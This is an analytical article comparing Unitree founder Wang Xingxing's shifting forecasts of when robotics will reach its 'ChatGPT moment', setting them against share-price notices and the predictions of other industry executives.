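Reports of the Hangzhou forecast differed. 财联社 and Yicai both reported that physical AI, Wang's other name for embodied intelligence, would very likely break through in "1-2 years or 2-3 years". Four days later, a Yicai article republished by 东方财富网 as *七个交易日累计涨幅超65%，宇树科技提示风险* (2026) presented the same two ranges as a fast case and a slow case. The "or" in the earlier reports could separate those two cases, but it could also be the kind of loose pairing of numbers that Wang had used in August 2025.

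He was more specific in an interview at the same event. Asked when physical AI would have its ChatGPT moment, he said it would come next year (2027) if progress is fast, perhaps the year after (2028) if it is slow, and in about five years (around 2031) at the latest, according to CCTV's *王兴兴接受央视采访：物理AI“ChatGPT时刻”最快明年到来* (2026).

In Wuzhen, Wang said that 2027 would 大概率, "very probably", be a tipping point for the robot industry or for robot models. This is his strongest statement about 2027, because he calls the date likely rather than making it depend on fast progress. It is also vaguer about what would happen, since a tipping point for "robot models" could be a striking new model that still fails the 80/80 test.

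At the same forum, Wang expected the problem of the last few millimetres to take one to three years to solve, so it would be solved in November 2027 at the earliest. If the tipping point depends on solving it, both predictions can come true only in the last eight weeks of 2027. The predictions don't conflict if the tipping point can come first, but Wang described the problem as the key remaining technical obstacle.

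The next day, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, he said aligning models with the physical world would take one to two years, 凤凰网科技 reported. Exactly a year earlier, at the same forum, he had talked about someone reaching the 80 percent threshold in 2026 or 2027. On 17 November he gave no date, but told the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that generalisation was the biggest challenge and that he expected a breakthrough soon, according to Caixin's *宇树科技王兴兴：机器人通用模型很快迎来突破 算力、量产仍有挑战* (2026).

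### The forecasts as calendar dates

To make Wang's forecasts easier to compare, the table shows each as a window of time, counted from the day he spoke or, for December 2025, from the day of the report. Here, "within one or two years" means one to two years, although the phrase also allows an earlier date. The table leaves out his June 2025 statement about chores and his November 2025 "if" statement because neither is a forecast of when the ChatGPT moment will come.

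| Date of forecast | Nearer case | Forecast window | Slower case or limit | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2025 | 1–3 years if fast | Aug 2026–Aug 2028 | 3–5 years at most | Aug 2028–Aug 2030 |
| 12 December 2025 | 1–2 years | Dec 2026–Dec 2027 | None reported | – |
| 17 March 2026 | 1–2 or 2–3 years at the fastest | Mar 2027–Mar 2029 | None reported | – |
| 22 July 2026 | 2–3 years at the fastest | Jul 2028–Jul 2029 | None reported | – |
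| 20 August 2026 | 2–3 years if fast | Aug 2028–Aug 2029 | 5 or even 10 years if slow | Aug 2031–Aug 2036 |
| 12 October 2026 | 1–2 years if fast | Oct 2027–Oct 2028 | None reported | – |
| 22 October 2026, speech | 1–2 or 2–3 years | Oct 2027–Oct 2029 | None clearly separate | – |
| 22 October 2026, CCTV | Next year if fast | 2027 | The year after if slow; about 5 years at the latest | 2028; by Oct 2031 |
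| 4 November 2026 | Next year, very probably | 2027 | None reported | – |

The fast cases of August 2025 and August 2026 almost meet. Counted strictly, the first ends on 9 August 2028 and the second begins eleven days later, though the figures are too round for such precision. The August 2026 fast case falls almost entirely within the August 2025 slow case. In 2025, Wang therefore described dates from late 2028 to the middle of 2029 as slow progress, and in August 2026 he described roughly the same dates as fast progress. By October 2026 he had reversed this, telling CCTV that 2028 would be slow.

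All of Wang's figures in August 2026 put the breakthrough after the end of 2027, though he said progress might be faster than he estimated. The July forecast had already pointed to 2028 or later. Twelve weeks later, the industry fair forecast again allowed for a breakthrough in late 2027, and by November Wang was calling one in 2027 probable.

Each time Wang repeats the same number of years, the predicted date of the breakthrough also moves later. His "two to three years" meant July 2028 to July 2029 when he said it in Xi'an, and August 2028 to August 2029 when he repeated it in Beijing a month later. The date moved further with "one to two or two to three years", which he said in August 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. The end of that range moved from August 2028 to March 2029 and then to October 2029. The October 2026 forecast, made in Hangzhou, put the breakthrough as far away as the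 August 2025 one had, with every date fourteen months later. It sounded like good news because people compared it with the Beijing forecast.

Forecasting the same wait each time is not necessarily a mistake. If a breakthrough has a one-in-three chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before, the average wait is three years, and it is still three years after a year without success. Wang seems to have some sympathy with this view. In Xi'an he said the timing of breakthroughs often involves a lot of chance, according to an account of the speech on the Chinese news portal ifeng. But the repeated forecast would then reflect only his belief about the yearly odds and would not show that the work is on schedule.

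Some of the windows overlap. A breakthrough in September 2028 would fit one of the cases in every row of the table except those for December 2025 and 4 November 2026. This is a weak test, because Wang's windows together cover every month from August 2026 to August 2036, so a breakthrough at any time in that decade would match at least one forecast.

### Did the outer limit go from five years to ten?

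Fortune described the Beijing forecast as a shift, because at the 2025 conference Wang had said the breakthrough would come within five years at the latest. Fortune's account of that remark matches the translated speech. Wang's longest estimate rose from five years to ten, and because he gave the second a year later, the latest date for the breakthrough moved six years, from August 2030 to August 2036.

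The evidence that Wang had given a ten-year limit before August 2026 is weaker, since it consists of Goldman Sachs's secondhand account of the 2025 conference and a February 2026 remark about adoption. If Goldman's account is right, he did not lengthen the limit in August 2026. If it is wrong, he raised it from five years to ten. In either case, he cut it to five years in October.

Five years from October 2026 is October 2031, more than a year after the limit Wang gave in 2025. The new limit is close to the five-year point in the slow case of his Beijing forecast. In effect, he kept the "5" from the Beijing forecast and dropped the "or even 10".

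The Beijing forecast more naturally refers to the ChatGPT moment than to robots in homes. But a forecast of ten years for homes would also fit well with one of five years for the ChatGPT moment, because in October, according to Securities Times, Wang expected robots to reach homes after commercial services and industry.

### Why the forecasts changed

New evidence best explains the October change, partly because Wang gave that explanation himself. A remark by his colleague Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, also supports it. On 22 July Chen said language models were powerful in the virtual world but had yet to show the same ability when controlling hardware, according to Nikkei Asia's *China’s Unitree says “GPT moment” for robots remains years away*. In October Wang was pleased with how GPT-6 did on the company's robots. If the tests went as well as he said, it was sensible to shorten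 his forecast.

However, he gave only his impression of the results. A robot that went from succeeding at 20 percent of unfamiliar tasks to 50 percent would impress its engineers and still be far from the threshold. He may also have been reacting to the general speed of AI progress, since he mentioned major updates every month or two and said his biggest mistake of the past decade had been not believing in AI enough. That speed is a reason to expect surprises, but it is little evidence about progress in touch.

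New evidence is a much weaker explanation for the longer forecast in August. Results from published tests of robots in unfamiliar places had improved over the previous year, and Wang did not point to a failed experiment. He may have learned from Unitree's own work that generalisation was harder than he had thought, but his diagnosis in August was similar to the one he gave in March.

A stricter definition explains even less, because Wang shortened his forecast when he adopted the 80/80 test in late 2025. He used the same two figures in March 2026, when he still allowed for 2027, and in August, when he no longer did.

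Wang restated the 80/80 test in Wuzhen on the day he gave his most optimistic date, so it is more likely that he thought robots were closer to the same target than that he had chosen an easier one. His definition could still have loosened in October, when he began to talk about a "tipping point" and about AI "breaking through" the physical world.

The differences between his audiences do not explain the differences between his forecasts. His speech at the partner conference allowed up to three years, a year more than at the industry fair ten days earlier. If he adjusted his optimism to the occasion, the conference should have produced his shortest timeline, because he wanted suppliers to prepare for factories that could make ten million robots a year. The purpose of a speech may still affect which half of a forecast he gives. In Xi'an he was urging people to get ready, and the earliest plausible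 date suits that purpose.

The August forecast is more consistent with the duties of a listed company. Wang mentioned no slower scenario in March or July, then added one the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when a missed promise could hurt investors. But his forecasts became bolder in October and November, while he was still running a listed company, so any caution the listing caused wore off within two months.

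By then the company was issuing its warnings separately from Wang's forecasts. On the evening of 20 October, after a sharp rise in its share price, it told investors that humanoid robots were at an early stage of commercialisation and that the technology's maturity was uncertain (东方财富网, *3个交易日大涨近30%，宇树科技提示风险*, 2026). Two days later Wang told CCTV that the ChatGPT moment might come the next year. The shares rose by the daily limit of 20 percent on 23 October, and the company issued another warning on 26 October.

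In its second notice, Unitree put its share price at 465 times its earnings, compared with an industry average of about 39, according to 张 (2026), in *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元*. It also warned that physical AI still had to overcome problems with perception, control and data to get from laboratory demonstrations to widespread use. This does not contradict Wang, because a laboratory breakthrough could come in 2027 and widespread use much later, but the notice was far more cautious than his forecast. The company also said it had found no media reports needing clarification that might greatly affect the share price, so it evidently did not think his forecast needed correcting.

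Wang may also have shortened his forecasts to support the share price, but there is no good evidence that he did. The shares had lost about half their first-day closing value by early October. However, they kept falling for three days after the industry fair, and the notice stated that Wang, who is the controlling shareholder, and the company's directors had not traded during the unusual price movements it covered.

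Many of the smaller differences arise because Wang speaks loosely. On 4 November he gave one to three years for the last few millimetres, and on 5 November he gave one to two years for aligning models with the physical world, which he treats as essentially the same problem. Anything that would take a year off the upper end is unlikely to have happened overnight, so a change of that size between two speeches means very little.

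The larger changes are harder to dismiss in this way. In the summer, Wang gave two forecasts that started in 2028. Between 12 October and 4 November, he allowed for a breakthrough in 2027 on four occasions, counting the Hangzhou speech and interview separately. He seems to have changed his mind, most likely because of GPT-6. The ten-year figure he gave in August is harder to explain. He may have been cautious after the listing, or briefly candid about how uncertain he was.

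### What other people in the industry expected

In July, Chen forecast two to five years, which runs from July 2028 to July 2031. He spoke in Tokyo on the same day that Wang said "two to three years at the fastest" in Xi'an. Their earliest dates match, but only Chen gave an upper limit. Chen, a senior Unitree executive, was still using five years as the long estimate a month before the Beijing speech, so ten years was probably not an established company position.

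Chen also expected trials to dominate through 2027 and commercial deployment to follow by 2030. If the ChatGPT moment took the full five years, deployment would come first. That is possible, since a factory can use a robot that does one job well, but it would reverse the order Wang expects.

Wang He of Galbot gave the most specific date, expecting the moment by 2028. Baptista reported that he defined it as robots doing about 70 to 80 percent of everyday tasks without specialised training. This target is somewhat easier than Wang Xingxing's, because 70 percent is enough and Wang He set no minimum share of unfamiliar settings, so a robot could meet it in 2028 and still fail the 80/80 test. The Next Web asked whether the similar percentages reflected real agreement among engineers or an industry talking point.

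A third founder gave a similar date for a different reason. In March 2026 Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics and co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, said robotics needed about two more years of breakthroughs to reach its "ChatGPT moment", which points to the spring of 2028, according to CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away*. He blamed a shortage of data, estimating that the industry had around 100,000 hours. ACE planned to reach 10 million hours by 2027.

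Wang Xingxing disagrees about the cause. In Wuzhen he said that building a thousand or even ten thousand robots to collect data was cheap and fairly easy, and that Unitree was wasting much of the data it already had. A hundred times more data could therefore bring little improvement if he is right. If Wang Xiaogang is right, robots could still lack the experience they need even with GPT-7 as an excellent planner.

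Their agreement on 2028 is therefore weaker support for the date than it seems. All of these forecasters also work for companies that make robots or the AI for them, and they benefit when customers and investors expect a breakthrough soon. The date is near enough to be attractive without being too soon to believe. Still, Wang Xingxing's October forecasts, including the slower scenario he gave CCTV, bring him close to the others again.
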